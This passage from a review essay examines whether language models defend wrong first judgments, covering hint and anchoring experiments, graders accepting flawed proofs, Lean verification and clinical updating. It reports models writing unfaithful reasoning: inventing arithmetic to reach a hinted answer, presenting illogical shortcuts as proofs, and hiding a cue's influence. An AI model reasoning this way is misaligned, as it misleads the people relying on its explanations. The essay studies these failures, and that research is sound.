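Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning to produce motivated reasoning. They call motivated reasoning and faithfulness "orthogonal phenomena", meaning that either can occur without the other. A model can reach its answer through the reasoning it writes down even when that reasoning is biased. When gpt-oss-20b settled on 2005, the wrong year for a researcher's award, its reasoning showed roughly how it reached that answer but favored 2005 from the start.

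Anchoring doesn't need any written reasoning. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) had models answer with a single letter after reading an irrelevant number, and the number still shifted their answers. A model can also acknowledge a cue it follows. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which DeepSeek R1 sometimes adopted an answer planted in the prompt and acknowledged it.

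They also describe a case with all of these faults at once. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation with invented arithmetic that ended in 4. An analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

| Case | Does the text misreport how the model got its answer? | Does the reasoning lean toward a conclusion? | Did an outside cue move the answer? |
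|---|---|---|---|
| Claude adds 36 and 59, then describes carrying the one | Yes | No | No |
| gpt-oss-20b guesses 2005 and talks itself into it | Apparently not | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek R1 adopts a planted answer and acknowledges it | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B picks a letter after reading an irrelevant number | No reasoning | No reasoning | Yes |
| GPT-4 denies that 9677 is prime, then invents a factor | Yes | Yes | No |
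| A model works backwards from "the answer is 4" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When a model defends a wrong first judgment, its reasoning always leans toward a conclusion, but the behavior doesn't require an outside cue or text that misreports where the answer came from. A study of hints or anchors can therefore miss this behavior entirely or detect a different one.

### What hint experiments measure

In an early test of faithfulness summarized by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

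In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. They also write that models "almost never admitted the hint's influence", which is a stronger claim than those two figures support.

The same model can mention hints at different rates in different studies. DeepSeek R1 mentioned them 59% of the time in an experiment by Chua and Evans and 74.8% of the time in *Lie to Me* (2026), where the average across 12 open models was 69.7%. The difference is probably due partly to the choice of hints and questions and partly to how each study decided what counted as a mention. In *Lie to Me*, switching to a second method of counting mentions lowered one model's rate from 81.0% to 71.9% and raised another's from 89.9% to 97.6%.

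Following a hint isn't necessarily a mistake. If a prompt says a professor favors option B, that's some evidence for B. The test detects influence that the model doesn't disclose, and the model may have had no first judgment of its own to defend.

### Is an explanation just more text?

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's self-explanations aren't explanations. When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, it predicts the next token, just as it did when it wrote the answer. It can't report facts about the weights and activations that produced the answer because it has no access to them. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" and objects even to "post hoc rationalization" because the phrase implies more introspection than the model is capable of.

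This is a good reason not to take such explanations at face value, but Sarkar goes too far in calling an accurate one theoretically impossible. When a model continues a conversation, it processes its earlier text with the same weights, so some of the information that led to the answer is still available. Researchers have to test whether the explanation draws on that information, and Claude's explanation of how it did addition didn't.

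The argument is weaker for a chain of thought that comes before the answer, because that text is part of the input that produces the answer and so can change what the answer is.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how often a model's reasoning leaves out a hint that changed its answer. They told three small models that a Stanford professor favored an option the model hadn't chosen. In other versions, they put the hint in the prompt's metadata or marked the option with black squares. When a model switched to the hinted option, its reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time.

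They then split the hint's effect into two parts. Let *x* be the question and *c* the reasoning the model writes for it, with *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ the versions with the hint, and let *p*ₕ be the probability of the hinted answer:

$$\text{Direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)]$$

$$\text{Indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

The direct effect is the effect of adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect is the effect of leaving the hint out of the question but swapping in the reasoning the model wrote with the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was positive for every model and task, so reasoning that didn't mention the professor still pushed the model toward the professor's answer. When the metadata gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger, which is closer to post hoc rationalization.

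Another of their arguments is less convincing. They sampled each model repeatedly and found that Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that its explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its attempts would have about an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 independent attempts. The language model they used to detect mentions was also inaccurate, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%.

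Much of the dispute is about whether leaving out a cause makes an explanation unfaithful. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to identify every causally important factor, which surely includes a hint that changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava count the omission as incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. For someone trying to correct a model, it is more useful to know whether the answer depends on the reasoning. If it does, fixing a bad step can fix the answer, even if the explanation omits the source of that step.

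### How sure the model was to begin with

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that two common signs of post hoc reasoning tend to appear on different questions. They first made three small models answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning. They treated the resulting probabilities as the model's prior belief, and measured its strength with normalized entropy:

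$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i \mid Q)\,\log P(A_i \mid Q)$$

Here *n* is the number of options and *P*(*A*ᵢ | *Q*) is the probability of option *i*. Low entropy means a strong belief. A model that gives four options equal probability scores 1, and one that puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others scores about 0.12.

The models then reasoned and answered again. Four stronger models voted on which answer the reasoning supported, and the researchers checked whether that matched the final answer. Mismatches were more common when the model's belief was weak. When its belief was strong, reasoning usually didn't change its answer. The reasoning was also shorter in these cases, and Mistral-7B, the model they studied most closely, gave fewer reasons for rejecting the other options.

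That last habit resembles what *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) calls pragmatic distortion, in which an argument emphasizes the points in its favor and plays down the rest. Such reasoning can be biased even when every statement in it is true.

So researchers who count mismatches will find most of the trouble where the model is unsure, while those who count unchanged answers will find most of it where the model is sure. Neither count cleanly measures whether a model is defending a wrong judgment, because an unchanged answer may be right, and a mismatch may be little more than noise when two options are nearly tied.

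Wan and colleagues also had one model answer questions using another model's reasoning, where that reasoning contradicted the answering model's first guess. On commonsense questions, Mistral-7B followed OLMo2-7B's reasoning 83% of the time when its own belief was weak, but only 51% of the time when it was strong. These figures don't account for whether OLMo2-7B's reasoning was correct, so some of this resistance may have been justified. When Mistral-7B used its own reasoning, its accuracy fell slightly on commonsense questions, from 71.1% to 69.0%, but rose from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra problems, where its beliefs presumably mattered less.

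### A first guess that loses

A first guess can influence a model's reasoning without determining its final answer. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made reasoning models answer each question 64 times without thinking, then compared these guesses with the answer the model reached after thinking. When the two were further apart, the reasoning was 21% to 43% longer, depending on the model and task. On one competition mathematics problem, DeepSeek R1's guesses were around 20. The model worked out the correct answer, 211, in the first part of its reasoning, then kept rechecking it.

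On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek R1's guesses were right 3.3% of the time and its final answers 76.7% of the time. So it usually abandoned its guesses, which is almost the opposite of defending a wrong first judgment.

Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and more checking, so the link between worse guesses and longer reasoning doesn't prove that the guess caused the extra reasoning. Dang and colleagues point out that the models took about equally long to reach their first answer whether the guess was close or far off, which suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the link. They also deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a model reached an answer, which cut the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53% with little loss of accuracy, and sometimes a gain. But a model that can't see the question can't check its answer against it, so it might stop sooner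 even if its first guess had no influence. In a more direct test, training wrong guesses into a model made it reason for longer, and training in correct ones made it reason for less time.

### Where an anchor acts

Irrelevant numbers shift people's valuations of property and even the sentences they give in court. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie et al., 2025) tested 11 language models for this effect on 100 questions. Some questions came with a related number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and others with an unrelated one, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. By the paper's criteria, models showed anchoring on 22% to 61% of questions, depending on the model. Reasoning models had the lowest rates, but they were also among the largest models tested.

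Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, made a fairer comparison by pairing each reasoning model with a similar model that doesn't reason. The reasoning models weren't reliably less biased, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring had the same direction as in people. Confirmation bias didn't, which is hard to explain if anchoring and confirmation bias are the same weakness. However, the study used only 30 scenarios to test all six biases.

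Owusu and colleagues searched four small models for the internal connections that carry an anchor's effect. In one example, the true answer was 27 days and the anchor was a number on a slot machine, either 15 or 49. They compared each prompt with a copy in which X's replaced the anchor. About two-thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high anchors, and the connections they found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other.

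Anchoring doesn't seem to happen in the same place in every model. In the Llama models the signal was concentrated in earlier layers, as Huang and colleagues had also found, but in the Qwen models it was in the middle and later layers. Training a model as an assistant also changed which connections mattered most, so a repair made before that training might not work afterward.

Making a model more confident could make it harder to anchor but worse at revising its mistakes. Owusu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while unsure models are swayed by anchors even when their answers are accurate. Wan and colleagues also found that strong beliefs made models less likely to follow reasoning that contradicted those beliefs.

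### Graders that see an earlier score

Developers often use one language model to grade another's work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on grading 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing score. In some runs, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which was chosen at random but always below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average in those runs. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1.

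They tried two remedies on one summary graded by GPT-4.1. The extra information lowered the summary's score by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 when they asked for step-by-step analysis, and 0.46 when they told the model to ignore earlier scores. The warning stopped the grade from varying with the particular score shown, but the grade still dropped whatever that score was. That isn't quite how an anchor works. GPT-4.1 may have treated a failed earlier attempt as information about the text, since nothing in the prompt indicated that the score was random.

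The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on real business messages that people had labeled for compliance. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it judged the messages without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when it saw the label. Someone who saw only the unchanged labels might think GPT-4.1 was defending its own judgment, when the judgment came from the older classifier.

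On 219 other messages, seeing a wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. The warning did help here, since accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. When the model reasoned step by step, the wrong label still lowered accuracy, from 68.0% to 62.6%.

### One experiment for all three

The best way to separate the three would be to move reasoning from one prompt to another. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues did part of this in *Thought Branches* (2025), using a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They found 40 exam questions where a hint made a wrong answer more likely, and for each question picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences of that chain into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish it 100 times, then repeated this with more and more of the text.

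The more text they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint biases many small choices along the way. But any chain of thought that ends in B will probably push a model toward B. To show what the hint contributed, researchers would also need to copy reasoning that reached B without a hint.

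A full experiment would add a cue to a random half of the runs and take three measurements:

1. For anchoring, compare how often the model gives the cued answer with and without the cue.
2. For leaning reasoning, move the reasoning written with the cue into a prompt without it. Have people who don't know about the cue check that reasoning for false claims and missing counterarguments.
3. For faithfulness, add the cue but keep the reasoning written without it, to find how much of the effect bypasses the text. Also check whether the original reasoning mentions the cue.

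Suppose the model answers B 20% of the time without the cue and 70% with it. If the moved reasoning alone raises B to 55% and the cue alone raises it to 30%, then most of the anchoring works through biased reasoning. If those figures were instead 25% and 60%, the reasoning would have little effect on the answer. In either case, reasoning that never mentions the cue omits a cause of the answer.

Researchers could study wrong first judgments by using the model's own first answer as the cue and showing or hiding it, as Kumaran and colleagues did. A judgment that the model never writes down is harder to test because researchers can't delete it from the prompt. They would need probes and activation steering instead.

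## Mathematics: do models check the reasoning or only the answer?

In mathematics, a step either follows from the earlier ones or it doesn't, so researchers can mark the reasoning separately from the answer. The two usually go together, and a model that checks only the last line can pass for a careful grader. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, pulled them apart. They made 1,001 solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, a set they call VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), and had nine reasoning models grade them. The solutions have one of four flaws:

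- **Missing premises:** the question leaves out a necessary fact, and the solution uses it anyway.
- **Shuffled steps:** the steps are in a random order.
- **Missing steps:** the solution skips an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning:** the solution asserts the answer in impressive language and never derives it.

Each grader gave a mark from 0 to 3. A grader passed if it gave a flawed solution less than 3, whether or not it identified the flaw.

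| Grader | Flawed solutions marked down |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| People | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

The models were able to do the mathematics. Each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and marked down at least 97.4% of solutions whose answers were also wrong. People solved 80.8% of their problems and did only about six percentage points worse when grading VAIR solutions.

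The comparison slightly overstates how well people did relative to the models. The 195 participants saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on them. People also marked down about 17% of flawless solutions, compared with at most 9.5% for any model, so they may have caught some of the flaws by luck.

In one case, GPT-5.4 didn't apply the marking standard it had been given. Its instructions included an example of a shuffled solution with a mark of 1 out of 3, but it gave full marks to a shuffled solution that worked out how many hours of a 52-hour show were left for Friday. Every line was true, but the solution used Thursday's 11 hours before calculating them. GPT-5.4 called the order "not ideal". Some of the models' failures look like leniency, and many teachers would forgive this one. Models caught most circular arguments, but all of them did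 badly on missing steps. People were close to chance on those.

### Excuses for a bad argument

Some models missed the flaw completely. Others noticed something odd and made up a reason to accept it, which Sun and colleagues call forced rationalization.

In the main example, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The "student" cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and a "Law of Categorical Consistency" and declares that he must have 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave this 3 out of 3. It described the invented principles as unnecessary, but credited the student with reasoning equivalent to *t* + 2*t* = 60, an equation the student never wrote.

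This example is slightly awkward because the student does say, under the jargon, that 20, when doubled to give the cars, completes the set of 60. This checks the answer without deriving it, so GPT 6 Astra was being generous more than it was inventing reasoning for the student. A case with DeepSeek R1 is clearer. Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stops after 20 miles, and stops again 15 miles before the end. The solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, "so" the stops are 25 miles apart, and never mentions the 15 miles. DeepSeek R1 noticed the gap, concluded that the student must have done the subtraction "internally", and gave full marks.

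The researchers labeled 100 evaluations by hand. The grader rejected the flaw in 65, missed it in 23 and rationalized it in 12, so rationalization made up about a third of the failures. A model labeled the rest. It agreed with the researchers on only 75 of the 100 they had labeled, and for closed models it had only a summary of the reasoning, so the rates based on its labels are rough.

In the same sample, the grader went through the solution line by line in 62 of the 100 evaluations and solved the problem first in only 38. This raises a doubt about the paper's explanation that models often solve the problem themselves, see that the answer matches, and approve the argument without checking it properly.

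In VAIR, models defend someone else's flawed argument for a correct answer. Because the mistake isn't their own, the results can't show that models persist in their errors. The results are still relevant to the mechanism because they show how models treat bad reasoning for a conclusion they accept.

### How the final answer affects the verdict

Sun and colleagues trained linear probes on four open models to test whether the models registered flaws that they didn't penalize. In gpt-oss-20b, a probe was about 89% accurate at distinguishing sound solutions the model had accepted from flawed ones it had rejected. The probe did worse than chance on flawed solutions the model had accepted. The researchers take this as evidence that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of the reasoning.

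A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict, because in its training examples the model had accepted every sound solution and rejected every flawed one. Such a probe would fail on flawed solutions that the model accepted.

A probe trained on all three groups gave more informative results. It identified 84.0% of shuffled solutions, while gpt-oss-20b caught 22.8% when grading them. The model's activations therefore contained information about the shuffling that its verdicts didn't reflect. But a probe may be able to detect jumbled text even if the model doesn't encode that the order matters. On missing premises, the probe did no better than the model (66.4% against 68.2%).

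The researchers tested this more directly with patching, which replaces activations from one run of a model with activations from another. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and changed the final answer by one, for example from 9 to 10. They then inserted the activations for the wrong answer into a run on the original text. This reversed 52% to 86% of verdicts, depending on the model.

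Patching shows that the verdict depends heavily on the final answer. It doesn't show that a right answer stops a model from noticing a flaw it would otherwise catch, because the patch also gives the model a new, valid reason to reject the solution. In one example, gpt-oss-20b had approved an empty argument for an algebraic answer that began with 21*a*⁵. After the patch, it rejected the solution because it read the coefficient as 22, but it still didn't object to the argument.

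Models trained to score individual steps have the same weakness. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 93.8% of solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of VAIR solutions. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training labels are partly to blame. To label a step cheaply, developers often have a model continue from that step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a gap in the reasoning and still reach the right answer, so the bad step gets a good label. Like outcome rewards, these labels depend on the final answer.

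### What happens after a model's own first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied models' own answers to five sets of math problems, collecting 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight open reasoning models. They used another model to mark every place where the reasoning reached a candidate answer, then compared each candidate with the next.

More than 90% of the time, the models kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2% of cases. The reasoning after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the text, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

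The 90% figure overstates the problem because it includes every time a model rechecked a right answer and kept it. Suppose a model's first candidate is right on 75 of 100 problems and its final answer is right on 78. It has corrected a net 3 of its 25 mistakes, or 12%, which is still a poor rate. In some of the other 22, the model may have switched to a different wrong answer rather than persisted with its first.

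The first candidate also came after more than half of the text, so it usually wasn't a snap judgment, and the model had often done most of its work by then. Models drop snap guesses more easily, and DeepSeek R1 usually abandoned its own in Dang and colleagues' study. The answers that models keep are mostly ones they have already reasoned their way to.

Kang and colleagues then trained two small models on chains of thought cut off after anywhere from one to six candidate answers, keeping the total length of the training text the same. Training on chains with six candidates instead of one raised accuracy by about four points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. Tsui's training on examples of self-correction had a much larger effect, but Tsui measured it on planted mistakes.

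If a model rarely repairs its first answer, a wrong early answer should predict a wrong final one. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 60 problems from a high school competition, with 64 chains of thought per problem. The researchers treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and had the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average. The correlation between early and final correctness was 0.60.

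Models start wrong and end wrong more often on harder problems, so difficulty explains part of the link between the two. The gap remained when the researchers grouped problems by difficulty, at 43% for the hardest group and 33% for the easiest. But a model that starts and ends wrong hasn't necessarily persisted, because it may have switched from one wrong answer to another.

Liao and colleagues also changed the first step directly. They took a model's write-up of a correct solution, deleted the sentences that announced the answer, and altered the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. Then they placed the edited write-up at the start of the model's reasoning, followed by "Alternatively".

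| Model | Accuracy with the right number | Accuracy with the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (7-billion-parameter version) | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The drop is very large, but the scores in the left-hand column are inflated because the unaltered write-up nearly reveals the answer. The researchers later built a benchmark of faulty first steps, on which the largest drop among eight models was 11.4%. The models in von Recum and colleagues' study recovered from planted mistakes far more often, perhaps partly because a model is less likely to start again when given a nearly complete solution with one wrong number.

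### Right answers without a proof

A model can state the right answer to a very hard problem and then present faulty reasoning as a proof. Arcuschin and colleagues tested six models on 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult competition for undergraduates. They kept only the solutions with correct answers and searched them for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", clearly illogical steps that the model doesn't acknowledge.

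One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* there are positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, found a solution for *n* = 1. For *n* = 2, it tried one set of numbers, which failed, and then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any *n* of 2 or more. The answer, *n* = 1, is right, but the model had not examined the constraints carefully.

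A real proof takes only a few lines. If *n* is 3 or more, *b* must be even, because 3*bⁿ* is the difference of two even numbers. Substituting this back shows that *a* is even, and then that *c* is too. Halving all three gives a smaller solution, which can be halved in the same way, but positive whole numbers can't be halved forever. For *n* = 2, the same argument works with divisibility by 3.

In a separate chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed that the step in its solution was an obviously invalid deduction. GPT-4 similarly rejected its own factor of 9677, but the selection of steps made Claude's agreement more likely, because Arcuschin and colleagues had used the same model with reasoning on to find the bad steps. DeepSeek R1 also classified its own shortcuts as illogical, and it had not been used to choose them.

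When the researchers reran the models on problems where they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% of the new solutions contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. The shortcuts therefore aren't random, and they probably cluster on problems like this one, where the answer is easy to guess but hard to prove. Reasoning models took shortcuts less often, by about 17 percentage points, and they also did better on the reversed yes/no questions.

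Most errors in reasoning that reaches a right answer are less serious. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 chains of thought that contained a mistake but reached a correct answer. In eight, the mistake was in an exploratory passage or the model repaired it. Seven had errors in side remarks, and another seven had calculation errors that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two had a real gap in the argument for the answer.

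A model can also correct a mistake without mentioning it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. The model gives the longest side as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two and gets the right perimeter. It never says that it changed the length, so anyone who relies only on its explanation would misjudge how well it revises.

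### Working backwards from 4

This evidence doesn't settle whether the conclusion produced the bad reasoning. The trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" comes closest to showing that it did. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5, but the cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.76.

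Researchers at Anthropic traced which internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) had led to the 0.8. Claude had divided the 4 from the user's hint by the 5 it was about to multiply by, which gave the number it needed. When they suppressed the features for "4" or for dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning ended at the new one.

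On an easier problem, which required the square root of 64, Claude got 8 whatever the user suggested and finished with the correct answer. So it worked backwards when it couldn't do the calculation. The trace covers one artificial example and doesn't show why the model attended to the hint. The answer it worked backwards from also came from the user, not from Claude. But the trace does show the whole sequence, from a conclusion to an invented step that supports it.

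Similar steps appear when researchers openly tell a model which answer to reach. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), models had to write the reasoning of a student who had reached a particular wrong answer. One model correctly derived 18, then arbitrarily changed the calculation to get 36. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that probes can detect that a model's reasoning will be biased toward a hint before the model has written any of it, which suggests that the Claude example isn't an isolated case.

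### When a computer checks the proof

Whether a model argues honestly matters less if something else checks the argument. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. It would reject proofs with most of the VAIR flaws: a missing step leaves a gap, a shuffled proof relies on results it hasn't established yet, and a circular proof assumes what it is supposed to prove. It would also reject a proof that relied on the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677.

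In December 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have its smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof of a counterexample. Readers can believe the result without trusting the model's account of how it found it, because the proof would be just as good if the model had guessed the conclusion and worked backwards.

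When Lean checks the proof, the theorem statement still needs checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Similarly, a model could add a missing premise to a theorem and correctly prove the changed version, which would answer a different question.

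OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, a little under half of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper could easily assume so. The Poincaré papers also state that there are infinitely many such spheres, which goes beyond the checked theorem. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the October papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

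Checking proofs is also getting easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. But a checker can only reject a bad proof. The model still has to give up the wrong conclusion, and few questions outside mathematics come with a statement that a computer can check.

### What would settle the question

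VAIR tests how models treat bad reasons, but only for right answers that someone else gave. Kang and colleagues studied models' own wrong answers, but didn't check the reasons that followed. A better experiment would check the reasons models give after their own wrong answers.

Researchers could easily test part of this by showing a model the same flawed solution with and without its last line, which gives the answer, and asking whether a particular step follows. Unlike patching, this doesn't add a new error. If the model catches more flaws without the answer, then seeing the answer makes it more likely to miss them.

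To test for persistence, researchers would collect problems on which a model's first candidate answer is wrong, then let the model continue from that point, once with the candidate visible and once with it deleted. They would translate each later step into Lean, so that its checker could identify the invalid ones, and ask the model about those steps in a separate chat. Problems on which the first candidate is right would serve as a control.

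A model may support its wrong answer with steps that it rejects in a separate chat. If it does this less often when the candidate answer is deleted, then the written answer is making the model stick to it. If deleting the candidate makes no difference, the model may have settled on the answer internally. A model that also accepts the bad steps in the separate chat probably can't do the mathematics.

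## Medicine: do models revise when the evidence changes?

Unlike a valid proof, a reasonable diagnosis can be overturned by a new test result. Doctors often revise their diagnoses, and a model that advises them has to do the same. Medicine is therefore a good place to look for models that defend a wrong first judgment, as long as it's clear whose judgment it was. A model that sticks to its own diagnosis may be defending it, but one that sticks to a diagnosis supplied by a doctor, a patient or an exam question may just be relying on its source.

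### Weighing one new finding

Medical schools use the script concordance test to measure this kind of updating. As *Effects of two different instructional formats on scores and reliability* describes it, each question gives a short account of a patient, a possible diagnosis and one new finding. The test taker says on a five-point scale whether the finding makes the diagnosis more likely, less likely or neither.

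In an invented example, a 58-year-old man has had chest pain since the morning, and his doctor suspects a heart attack. The doctor then presses on the man's ribs, which reproduces the pain. Answers range from −2 (a heart attack is much less likely) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (much more likely). Tenderness like this suggests a strained muscle but doesn't rule out a heart attack, so −1 is a reasonable answer.

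Other answers can earn points too, because the score reflects how well the test taker agrees with a panel of experts (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*). The panel's most popular answer usually earns a full point, and the others earn credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six of ten experts choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

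Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave ten models 750 of these questions, drawn from ten datasets. PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes the study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, OpenAI's o3 came first with 67.8% and GPT-4o second with 63.9%. Overall, the models did about as well as first- or second-year medical students and worse than senior residents, who are doctors near the end of their specialist training.

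About 30% of the questions added a detail that should have made no difference. The models treated these details as significant about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing, since four of the five possible answers treat the detail as significant. The models almost never chose the middle option, which treats it as irrelevant. This may be because the questions in most exams include only details that matter.

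Partial credit also reduces the effect on the scores. If o3 had earned nothing on nine-tenths of these questions, it would have needed about 93% on the rest to reach 67.8%. It must have earned some partial credit, or ignored irrelevant details more often than the other models.

McCoy told The Gateway that the newer reasoning models were especially bad at ignoring such details. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 fully qualified doctors. There, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, below GPT-4o at 63.6%. But long reasoning doesn't always lower scores, since o3 is also a reasoning model and beat GPT-4o in the later version.

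Giving weight to an irrelevant detail is an overreaction to evidence, which looks more like the opposite of defending a first judgment. The 90% figure combines cases where the models read the details as support for the suggested diagnosis with cases where they read them as evidence against it. It therefore doesn't show whether they usually read the details as support, which would be confirmation bias. The suggested diagnosis also came from the question, so the models had no judgment of their own to defend.

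ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports McCoy's broader view that advanced models often fail to update when a patient's information changes, and that some training meant to make models more helpful has made them more overconfident. McCoy also worries that models "will explain a mistake in a way that makes you agree with them". The test scores don't measure how persuasive the explanations are, and in Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, post hoc explanations had only a small effect on whether people accepted wrong answers.

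### A model's own estimate in intensive care

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested models on their own earlier judgments. They used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator, to create up to four snapshots of each patient, at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission. For each snapshot, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours.

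In one version, the model received only the patient's data. In the other, it also received its assessment from the previous snapshot, including its estimate and the evidence it had listed for and against. It then had to indicate whether it was keeping or revising that assessment. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, run without a chain of thought.

Seeing its earlier assessment increased the model's error in 46.2% of the 4,580 later snapshots, reduced it in 30.3%, and made no difference in the rest. Zeng and Zhang found the same pattern in seven other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and when they had Qwen3-8B predict which patients would need drugs to raise their blood pressure.

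A general increase in the models' estimates would produce much the same result as reliance on outdated estimates, which is the obvious explanation. When Qwen3-8B was given its earlier assessment, its new estimates were also 9.5 percentage points higher on average. At least half of the snapshots came from patients who never went on a ventilator, and for those patients any increase counts as more error.

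Qwen3-8B was also very bad at the task. Its AUC was 0.545 without the earlier assessment and 0.541 with it, where 0.5 is guessing. Without the earlier assessment, its Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened) was 0.281, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% for every patient. Because the model had so little skill to begin with, it's hard to say what a good revision would have looked like.

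Zeng and Zhang also tried two warnings. One told the model to assess the current evidence before looking at its earlier estimate, and the other told it that the earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date. Each reduced the pull of the earlier estimate by a little over one percentage point. Neither reduced the error, and the second slightly increased it. This fits the idea that most of the extra error had another cause, although the pull changed too little to test that well.

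### Good news and bad news

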